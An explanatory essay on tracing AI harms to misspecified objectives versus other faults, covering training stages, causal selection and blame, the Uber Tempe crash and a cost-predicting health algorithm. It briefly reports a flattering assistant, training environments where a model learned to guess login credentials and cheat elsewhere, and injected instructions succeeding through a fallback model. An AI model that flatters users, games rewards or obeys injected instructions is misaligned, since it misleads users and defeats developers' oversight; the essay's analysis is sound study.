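# Whether errors in deployed AI systems can be traced to a wrongly set objective, and why that matters for correction

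## How an AI system gets its objective

In machine learning, an objective is the target that a system's training or its instructions set for it. Programmers of older software wrote out the steps a program should take, whereas developers of most current AI systems set a target, and an automatic training process repeatedly adjusts the system until it scores well on that target. Such a system can do exactly what its training rewarded and still cause harm, because someone chose the wrong target or because the target allowed behavior nobody had anticipated. Anyone investigating the harm has to work out whether this happened and, if so, where the wrong target came from.

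If a chat assistant tells a user that his unsound business plan is brilliant, and he invests his savings in it and loses them, the mistake could have several sources. The people who rated the assistant's answers during training may have preferred flattering ones. The company that runs the service may have instructed the assistant to be encouraging, or the user may have asked for a pep talk. Correcting the wrong source would not fix the problem.

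### Intended, written and learned objectives

The word "objective" can refer to three different things. The *intended objective* is what the people responsible for a system want it to achieve. In an invented example, the managers of a video service want its recommender to leave viewers satisfied. The *written objective* is the target that someone actually put into the system, which can be a label, a loss or reward function, a weighting or an instruction. Server logs do not record satisfaction, so the engineers train the recommender to choose the videos that people will watch for the most minutes. Watch time is the written objective here, and it is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people want. The *learned objective* is what a trained system tends to bring about, as shown by its behaviour across situations. After training, this recommender favours long videos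 that promise an answer and hold it back until the last minute.

Suppose people watch video A, one of the slow ones, for 30 minutes on average and rate it 2 out of 5 in a survey. They watch video B for 12 minutes and rate it 5. A scores higher on watch time alone. After hearing complaints, the engineers change the score to minutes + *w* × rating, where *w* is a weight they have to pick. A now scores 30 + 2*w* and B scores 12 + 5*w*, so B scores higher only when *w* is greater than 6. With *w* = 5, the service still recommends A even though the formula includes satisfaction. Picking the weight did as much to set the objective as choosing watch time, though it probably felt like a technical detail to the person who picked it.

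*Objective misspecification* is a mismatch between the intended and the written objective, and the video service is a clear example. The learned objective can also differ from the written one, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Google DeepMind (2022) stressed that this can happen even when the specification is correct.

Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind drew a similar three-way division in 2018, into ideal, design and revealed specifications. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate it with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the robot is meant to do, which is to move the mug in reasonable time and break nothing. The design specification is the formula the engineers write, perhaps one that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification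 is how the robot behaves in the real world. This is slightly broader than the "learned objective". If a motor fails and the robot drops the mug, the drop is part of the revealed specification but isn't evidence of what the robot learned to aim for.

### Where training sets the target

Training requires a numerical target, so engineers write an *objective function*. Its value is usually higher when the system performs worse, and training adjusts the system's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower that value. In reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trying actions and receiving scores, the function is a reward and training adjusts the parameters to raise it. The function is calculated from the system's performance on data, so the target also depends on which data engineers choose.

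Amazon's experimental résumé screener shows how an AI system can get an objective its developers did not intend. According to Rudner and Toner, the tool was trained on the résumés of people the company had previously hired, and it rated applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the objective it wrote favored candidates who resembled past hires, so the tool marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". This could happen without anyone writing a rule about gender. The engineers noticed the problem after several months, and it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool.

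A large language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, is trained in several stages, each with its own target. In the first, *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Rudner and Toner regard this as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving sensible answers. The formula for this target is simple and well known in the field, but the text differs from one developer to another.

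*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) usually follows, training the model to imitate example answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on finding out which texts a model was trained on, describes SFT as next-word prediction again, but on pairs of prompts and responses. So the formula hardly changes, and the examples almost entirely determine the new objective. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that humans or existing models write its examples.

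*Preference optimisation* trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use human rankings to build a separate reward model that predicts what people will prefer, then train the language model on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. The overview also lists two weaknesses in the human data it reviews. The labellers were an unrepresentative group, and the text was almost all in English.

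Preference data often records which of two answers somebody liked better. Part of the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was made without that comparison, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For 125,000 pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, Qwen3-0.6B, using the rule of thumb that the bigger model writes better answers. The rule is sensible and easy to apply, but any other difference between the two models, wanted or not, can also become part of the target.

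Developers also use reinforcement learning more broadly. The model writes responses, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. That score is the *reward signal*. It may come from a reward model, from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from another language model that grades the response against a rubric (a list of criteria) and combines the grades into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes "what you reward and how much" as a central difficulty, even when an answer can be checked, since developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length. This is the same weighting problem as in the video service, with many more terms. OpenAI says the set of reward signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour that training produces.

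Much of this scoring now happens inside practice tasks that developers call environments, such as a simulated computer on which the model must complete an errand. Developers can set an objective there without meaning to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some of the company's computer-use environments had inadvertently rewarded guessing login credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in other environments. Anthropic audited every environment in that part of the training mix and removed the affected ones from future runs.

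The order of the stages varies as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several open models whose developers released a saved copy after each stage. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, with a further alignment stage at the end. One line of Olmo 3 went directly from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no SFT. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a model went through a particular stage, or that the stages came in a particular order.

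### What people set after training

After training, written instructions set part of the system's objective. The *system prompt* is text that the company running a service places before each conversation. It can change the system's behaviour overnight without changing the trained model. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

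The deploying company also controls settings outside the prompt: memory of past conversations, custom instructions, filters, monitoring, and the choice of which model answers. An investigator who knows only the product's name can end up looking for a weakness in the wrong model. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passes some requests in sensitive fields to other Claude models. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in coding tasks, and about 64% of the requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through this fallback, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself were affected.

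The user's request comes last and competes with the instructions above it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to rank instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. Users and developers can override defaults but not the hard safety rules. For example, a user who asks for mockery should generally get it despite a default policy against abuse. If the man with the business plan had asked only for encouragement, an investigator would want to know whether the rules let that request take priority.

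### Who decides, and who can see the record

| Place where an objective is set | Who usually decides | Record it leaves | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or proxy | Product managers and engineers, or whoever collected the old data | Training code, design notes, the data itself | The developer |
| Pre-training data | The developer's data team | Crawl logs, filtering code, the mix of sources | The developer; anyone, for a few fully open models |
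| SFT examples | Staff, outside writers or another model | Files of prompts and answers, instructions to writers | The developer and its suppliers; anyone, for a few fully open models |
| Preference data | Crowd workers, users, an AI judge or a rule of thumb | Pairs of answers with a winner, guidelines for raters | The developer and its suppliers; anyone, for a few fully open models |
| Reward signals and their weights | Research and engineering staff | Scoring code, configuration files, scored transcripts | The developer; outsiders see what it chooses to publish |
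| System prompt | The company that runs the product | The text and its earlier versions | That company, and the public if it publishes them |
| Deploying company's settings | The same company, within limits the developer sets | Configuration files, change logs | That company, and the developer for its own part |
| User's request | The user | The conversation log | The user and the provider, for as long as they keep it |

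For most commercial models, the right-hand column depends on the developer, and disclosure has been declining. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of companies that build large models, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the most opaque areas. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, so existing firms becoming more secretive may not explain the whole fall.

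OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, is a fair example of what the public is told about training. It lists the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words), the top band on the form, and names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The training data may also include interactions with ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs, along with synthetic text from earlier OpenAI models and material from working professionals. The form's questions are mostly about sources and copyright, which it may cover well enough, but it has no field for reward signals or their weights, so nobody could use it to find out why an assistant flatters people.

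*Olmo 3* (2025) is at the other extreme. Its developers released the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model for every stage of training, so outsiders can compare the model before and after a given stage and inspect the data used in that stage. Most of what independent researchers can establish about the origins of a behaviour therefore comes from models like this one. These models are less capable than the leading commercial systems, and how well the findings apply to those systems is an open question.

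Developers hold far more records, perhaps more than they can read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, across thousands of environments. An AI model wrote the summaries, Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full (about one in every 3,750), and a human examined the noteworthy claims directly. Logs of users' requests may not last. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that users of Claude Fable 5 must allow their data to be kept for 30 days. If a harm comes to light after a provider has deleted its log, the user's own copy may be the only one left.

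A company can also leave a record of the objective it intended by writing it down. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which has been public since 2024 and includes text from dozens of employees. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour the company wants but not how the models are trained. The document therefore helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake or a choice, but is much less useful for finding the source of a mistake. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the document. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no training covers every situation.

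A modern language model has no single objective function. It is trained to predict the next word over trillions of tokens, to imitate examples, to give answers that are preferred over others, and to earn rewards from what may be thousands of environments, with weights that somebody chose. It also receives instructions in ordinary language, which no training formula contains. Even the intention behind the model is a ranked collection of rules. The flattering assistant therefore had no single objective, but one can still ask which of its many targets favoured flattery and who set that target.

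The lost savings raise two further questions. The first, about *blame*, is whether some person or organisation did wrong and deserves criticism or sanction for it. The second, about repair, is which feature of the system, or of the process that made it, would keep the assistant from praising the next bad plan if it were changed. That feature is the *fault*, in a sense that implies no guilt.

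## Blame for a harm and the fault that can be fixed

Whether anyone deserves blame for the lost savings depends on what they knew and what else they could have done. A feature counts as a fault if people could change it and the change would prevent the error, both in the original case and in others like it. Nobody's conduct is part of this test, so one can find that somebody did wrong even when there is nothing left to repair.

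Suppose a user asks the assistant for pure encouragement about his business plan, deletes the warning it adds at the end, and shows the rest to his aunt so that she will invest. He deserves blame, but the assistant did roughly what a pep talk requires, and changing it to stop him would also deny encouragement to people who want it for honest reasons. Blaming the right person can also leave the fault unfixed. If a manager ignored warnings that raters were rewarding flattery, the company may have good reason to dismiss her, but dismissing her won't stop the model from flattering users.

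The reverse case is a fault with nobody to blame. Suppose a thousand raters each had a slight and reasonable preference for the warmer of two answers, and nobody had grounds to expect these preferences to add up to an assistant that praises everything. The company can still give the raters' scores less weight, or add examples in which the discouraging answer wins. Somebody may be to blame for not testing for flattery before release, depending on what people knew about it at the time, but the repair is the same either way. If the company learns of the problem and does not fix it, it deserves blame from then on, even though the fault existed earlier.

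### Choosing one condition as "the cause"

People who argue about what caused a harm often agree on the facts. The man would have kept his savings if the raters had liked blunter answers, if the company had not told the assistant to be encouraging, if he had asked a friend, or if the model had been unable to write English. Philosophers use the term *causal selection* for picking one of many necessary conditions like these and calling it "the cause". Which one a person picks depends a good deal on their purpose.

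R. G. Collingwood argued in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) that the choice depends on control. In practical matters, he wrote, a cause is something that people can produce or prevent, and thereby produce or prevent its effect. His example is a car that skids on a bend, hits the kerb and turns over. For the driver, the cause is that he took the corner too fast. For the county surveyor it is the road surface, and for the manufacturer it is the design of the car. Each identifies a different factor that they can control, and all three can be right.

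This works very well for repair, but it is an optimistic description of real disputes, because people facing blame tend to name the condition that someone else could have changed.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), stayed closer to the way courts and ordinary speakers use the word "cause". On their account, people call a condition the cause when it departs from what normally happens or is a free and deliberate human act. Nobody says that oxygen caused a house fire, though the fire needed it. But in a factory that has to keep oxygen away from a process, an oxygen leak would be the cause of a fire. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) retell another of their cases in *Responsibility and Blame*. A throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken near a forest, and just as the fire is about to go out, B deliberately pours oil on it. For Hart and Honoré,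 only B caused the forest fire.

Anyone repairing a system can sensibly start by looking for what is abnormal, because a behaviour that appeared last week probably came from something that changed last week. This works badly for faults that were there from the start, because everyone has come to regard them as normal. It also draws attention to people's lapses, because they break rules, and away from bad designs, which may be working just as their engineers intended.

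In *Doing and Deserving* (1970), Joel Feinberg distinguished three purposes for naming a cause. Someone who wants an explanation picks the condition that makes a puzzling event understandable (the lantern criterion), someone who wants control picks the condition they can change (the handle criterion), and someone who wants to assign blame picks the condition that involves a person's wrongdoing (the stain criterion). For the flattering assistant, these criteria could easily give three different answers: the raters' taste for warmth explains the behaviour, the weight on their scores is the thing to adjust, and the manager who ignored the warnings did wrong. An investigator who writes "the cause was the manager's negligence" has applied the stain criterion, and an engineer who reads that sentence as advice on what to change won't learn how to fix the assistant.

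### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is ambiguous in much the same way. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt a scheme of Hart's to sort the word's meanings into four groups.

An actor is *causally* responsible for an event if it was a cause of it, even if it wasn't the main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. By this test, two reward signals can both be causes of the flattery even if each would have produced it alone. Deleting either one would leave the flattery in place, but each is a necessary element of a sufficient set. An AI system can be causally responsible for something, just as a storm can.

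*Role* responsibility is mostly forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as checking the raters' work. Porter and colleagues add that a role ought to be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example of an unrealistic task is requiring a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

*Legal liability* exposes an actor to punishment or an obligation to pay. A crime generally requires an act and a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. A negligence claim requires that the actor owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm.

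Moral responsibility has two levels, attributability and accountability. An event is attributable to an actor who caused it voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Holding the actor accountable, and so blaming them, also requires showing that they fell short of a moral duty or a standard of care. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility because they cannot choose to act otherwise, and cannot bear legal responsibility because no legal system treats them as persons.

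On this scheme, causal responsibility is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but never sufficient for either. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note an exception in *What's my role?*. One actor can be vicariously responsible for another's conduct without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer has to pay for what an employee did.

NHS England, which runs England's public health service, advises people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" entirely, since people so readily link it with blame and legal liability. Porter and colleagues reply that causation is necessary for blame but is only one of several conditions. An investigator can therefore call a nurse's action a cause of an injury without implying that she did anything wrong. Investigators who overstate the worry about blame may learn less from incidents.

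The logic is right, but it does not fully address the guidance, which is about how people hear the word "cause". A nurse who finds her name under the heading "Causes" may not think about necessary and sufficient conditions. The argument also leaves open the empirical question of whether staff talk less freely to investigators who use the word. Investigators could perhaps get most of the benefit by keeping the causal analysis but naming features of the situation instead of people, such as two drugs with near-identical labels in the same tray.

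To repair a system, people need to establish causal responsibility, so they know what to change, and role responsibility, so they know whose job it is to change it. They can usually go ahead with the repair while other kinds of responsibility are still in dispute.

### Putting numbers on responsibility

Saying that something was *a* cause leaves out how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure. If a factor was not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it was, the degree is

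1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone.

Their example is an election with eleven voters. Suppose the winner gets all eleven votes. If one voter had switched, the same person would still have won, 10 to 1. A single voter's choice decides the result only if five others switch first, making the vote 6 to 5. So *k* = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the real vote was 6 to 5, nobody else has to switch, so *k* = 0 and each of the six majority voters has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

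The number *k* has some practical use. Suppose eleven scoring rules vote on each answer during training, the majority wins, and all eleven favour flattery. An engineer has to correct six of them to change the outcome. If she corrects only one, flattery still wins, and she might wrongly conclude that the rule was harmless.

Chockler and Halpern then add what the agent knew. Before acting, an agent considers various situations possible and gives each some probability. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across those situations, weighted by the probabilities:

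degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability × degree of responsibility)

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0, or 1/10.

The degree of blame depends heavily on whose probabilities go into the calculation. If a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure, not knowing that it could, his responsibility is 1 but his blame, by his own beliefs, is 0. If the side effect is well documented in the medical literature, a lawyer will argue that the court should use the beliefs the doctor ought to have had, which make his blame high. The formula works with either set of beliefs but does not determine which one to use.

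Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that neither measure accounts for the agent's intentions or the alternatives open to it, both of which matter for a moral judgement. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the first measure, degree of responsibility. The results also depend on the model used. For example, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a simple model and can be 1 in a more detailed one.

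Neither number is enough for choosing a repair, because neither includes how hard a change would be to make or how well it would work. In the 6 to 5 vote, all six majority voters score 1, though a phone call might have swayed one of them and nothing would have swayed another. Requiring seven votes to win would also have changed the result, but that rule gets no score unless whoever builds the model includes it. In another of the paper's cases, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. The paper gives each person 1/2. By its own definition each should get 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch, but the two scores are equal either way. The smallest sufficient repair was to take one pound off either pile.

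Whether the doctor knew of the danger also doesn't help identify the fault that can be fixed. His ignorance may excuse him, but a warning on the packet is as useful as it would have been if he had known.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, while an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

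The car's radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then classed her as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as something new that was standing still, or as traffic moving along the next lane. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

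The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about violent braking at false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause so that the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if braking within its permitted limit could still avoid the crash. It could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

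Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking away from the road, down towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB concluded that her phone, which was streaming a television show, was there. Her lawyers said that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

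Prosecutors considered the company first. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the file to a neighbouring county, whose attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. The defence replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was only a matter of time. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil court examined its conduct.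 Ryan and colleagues list the company's failings, mark each as a causal contribution, and write "not tested" under liability. Porter and colleagues cite the case as one where the nearest human operator bore the liability for a much longer chain of failures.

The NTSB's stated purpose is prevention, and it does not assign legal fault. Its rules still call for a "probable cause", and it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's thin oversight. This choice of probable cause fits Hart and Honoré's account of causation, because a driver watching television breaks a rule, while the software was doing what its engineers had designed it to do.

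The board's six recommendations are addressed to the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor-vehicle officials, and Uber. None concerns Vasquez. So in the same document, the investigators picked one condition as the cause and recommended changes to others.

| Condition | What a change would probably have done | Change made by late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver not watching the road | Left her 2 to 4 seconds to react, likely enough to avoid the crash or soften it | Uber added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |
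| One operator in the car | Nobody tested this; a second person might have seen Herzberg or kept the driver alert | Uber went back to two operators |
| Software lost track of Herzberg and could not predict a mid-block crossing | In Uber's simulation, later software braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her | Uber changed both features |
| One-second pause, and no hard braking just to soften a crash | Reduced the speed of impact | Uber removed both rules |
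| Volvo's own emergency braking switched off | In Volvo's simulation, avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact to under 10 mph in the rest | Uber left it on |
| No state review of testing plans | Nobody tested this | None |

The simulations deserve some caution because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, Uber was testing new software against a crash its engineers knew in detail, and both companies were assessing their own products. Independent testing supports the result for Volvo's braking. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

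Chockler and Halpern's measure does little to help choose among these conditions. Take a simple model in which an attentive driver, Volvo's braking or the later software would each have prevented the crash. The crash then needed all three to be missing, so *k* = 0 for each, and each scores 1. They differ in the work needed to fix them. Uber had switched off Volvo's system because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. To turn it back on, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on the ranking. Keeping a person alert for hours beside a machine that rarely fails is a much harder problem. The NTSB reviewed the research and concluded that humans are very poor at it.

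Considering what Uber and Vasquez each knew makes Uber look worse but does not excuse Vasquez. She knew that the company forbade phone use. Uber knew that operators broke this rule, because it had caught 18 of them doing so in the eleven months to February 2018. It also trained operators to expect jaywalkers, whom they routinely encountered, but the software they supervised did not account for jaywalking.

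How much blame the company deserves is debatable. Ryan and colleagues treat its poor safety culture as morally attributable to it, but its inadequate risk analysis as merely causal, because heavy pressure to deliver may have made that failure involuntary. This reasoning is fair to an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but less convincing as an excuse for the company. The fix is to do the risk analysis, however the blame is assigned.

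The strip between the carriageways had a decorative brick X that looked like a footpath. After the crash, the city of Tempe replaced it with rocks, a repair that involved no blame. The NTSB could not establish how Herzberg had reached the strip, so nobody knows whether the bricks contributed to the crash.

By itself, the criminal case put one woman on probation, five years after the crash and long after Uber had laid her off. It may also have persuaded other safety drivers to put their phones away. But Uber had already tried punishing individuals. Of the 18 operators it caught, it dismissed nine and retrained nine. That is not strong evidence that punishment fails, since supervisors rarely looked at the videos and operators had little reason to expect to be caught. Still, Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and a replacement would have had the same long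 stretches with nothing to do. If the replacement had looked away at the wrong moment, the software would still have lost track of Herzberg.

The NTSB's findings point to changes that would have protected her even with a distracted driver. Uber had made most of them by 20 December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads, and the NTSB had been telling the company about safety problems during the investigation. Uber made these changes before Polk's letter and the NTSB's published report, and more than four years before the guilty plea. By the time of the plea, Uber had long since announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). The repair therefore did not have to wait for a verdict. Blame may still have mattered, because Uber was under heavy public pressure, and fear of what a court might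 say could well have hurried the engineers.

Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test. The state did not change its testing rules, and in November 2019 the NTSB observed that any other developer could still test there exactly as Uber had on the night of the crash.

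## Wrong objectives and the faults mistaken for them

The Uber car began to slow too late for two unrelated reasons. Its software kept losing track of Herzberg, which was a failure of ability, and its engineers had chosen to build in the one-second pause, which better vision would not have removed. To a bystander, both faults would have looked like a car that didn't brake.

The assistant's flattery could also have several causes. Its training may have rewarded flattery, which would be objective misspecification. Or the raters may have rewarded praise only for plans that deserved it, while the model learned to praise all plans, which would be goal misgeneralisation. The model may have been unable to follow a cash-flow forecast, or the user's spreadsheet may have contained last year's rents. The company may have required enthusiasm in its system prompt, or a software bug may have sent the question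 to the wrong server. All six faults can produce the same cheerful answer, and retraining the model on better preferences would do little to fix most of them.

An investigator can often tell a wrong objective from other faults by changing only one part of the system and checking whether the error disappears. The best-known example involves a wrong label.

### The health algorithm that predicted costs

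Large US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms. The researchers had access, rare for outsiders, to its inputs, scores and objective function, along with the patients' medical records.

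The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year, without using race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

Patients with the same score should be about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, white patients averaged 3.8 active chronic conditions and Black patients 4.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. To see how this affected admissions, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the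 automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used people's actual illnesses that year, which no algorithm could know in advance, so 46.5% shows the size of the gap but is not a realistic goal for a repair.

The cause was the label the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which was a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, low trust in doctors, and doctors' own prejudices. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were even when it predicted their costs accurately.

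Suppose Ruth has five chronic illnesses but will cost only $7,000 next year because she can't get time off for appointments, while Carl has four and will cost $9,000. A perfect predictor of costs would rank Carl ahead of Ruth, even though she has more illnesses. This suggests testing for misspecification by using the written objective to score both the harmful result and the result people wanted. If the harmful result scores better, the objective is wrong. The video service's formula, which gives ratings a weight of 5, also fails this test.

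Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, regard bias from a mismeasured proxy as harder to detect than other kinds. One reason is that ordinary accuracy checks compare predictions with the same wrong label that the model was trained to predict. The health algorithm did well on such checks.

To confirm the diagnosis, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same patients, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk in data held back from training.

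| Label the algorithm learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

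Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new top group accounted for somewhat less of total spending, but that matters only to someone who wants to find expensive patients. This is strong evidence because the algorithms differed only in the label.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of that reduction was expected, because the new label was much closer to the measure of success. The 84% comes from an experiment and does not describe any change in patients' care. The collaborators hoped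 to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

Doctors who saw the scores corrected only a little of the bias, so their review was a poor substitute for fixing the label. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

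Finding a better label usually requires someone to have measured the thing people care about. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a method that can reduce the amount of data needed. The paper reports that in the health-cost case, data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. But AEquity can only choose among labels that someone has already recorded.

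### When the target was right and the system learned another

In goal misgeneralisation, the written objective would have penalised the bad behaviour, but training never produced a situation in which that behaviour differed from the intended one. The standard example is CoinRun, a small video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it and rewarded them for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

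The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents had learned something closer to the second.

This behaviour differs from the health algorithm's because the reward formula already favours what the designers wanted. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so rewriting the formula would be pointless. Lack of ability is also an unlikely explanation, because an agent that couldn't play would have fallen into pits.

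The repair is to change the training situations so that the two goals require different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. This repair is easy in a game where everyone knows which feature stayed the same during training. With a deployed language model, an investigator first has to guess what the unwanted goal might be, and the model's behaviour may fit several guesses equally well.

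### Weak systems and bad records

A system lacks capability when it cannot do the task well enough even with the right target. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure. It returned a list of things *not* to do, because the language model behind it handled negation badly. Nobody had set a target that favoured dangerous first aid, so a better model with the same target would fix the problem.

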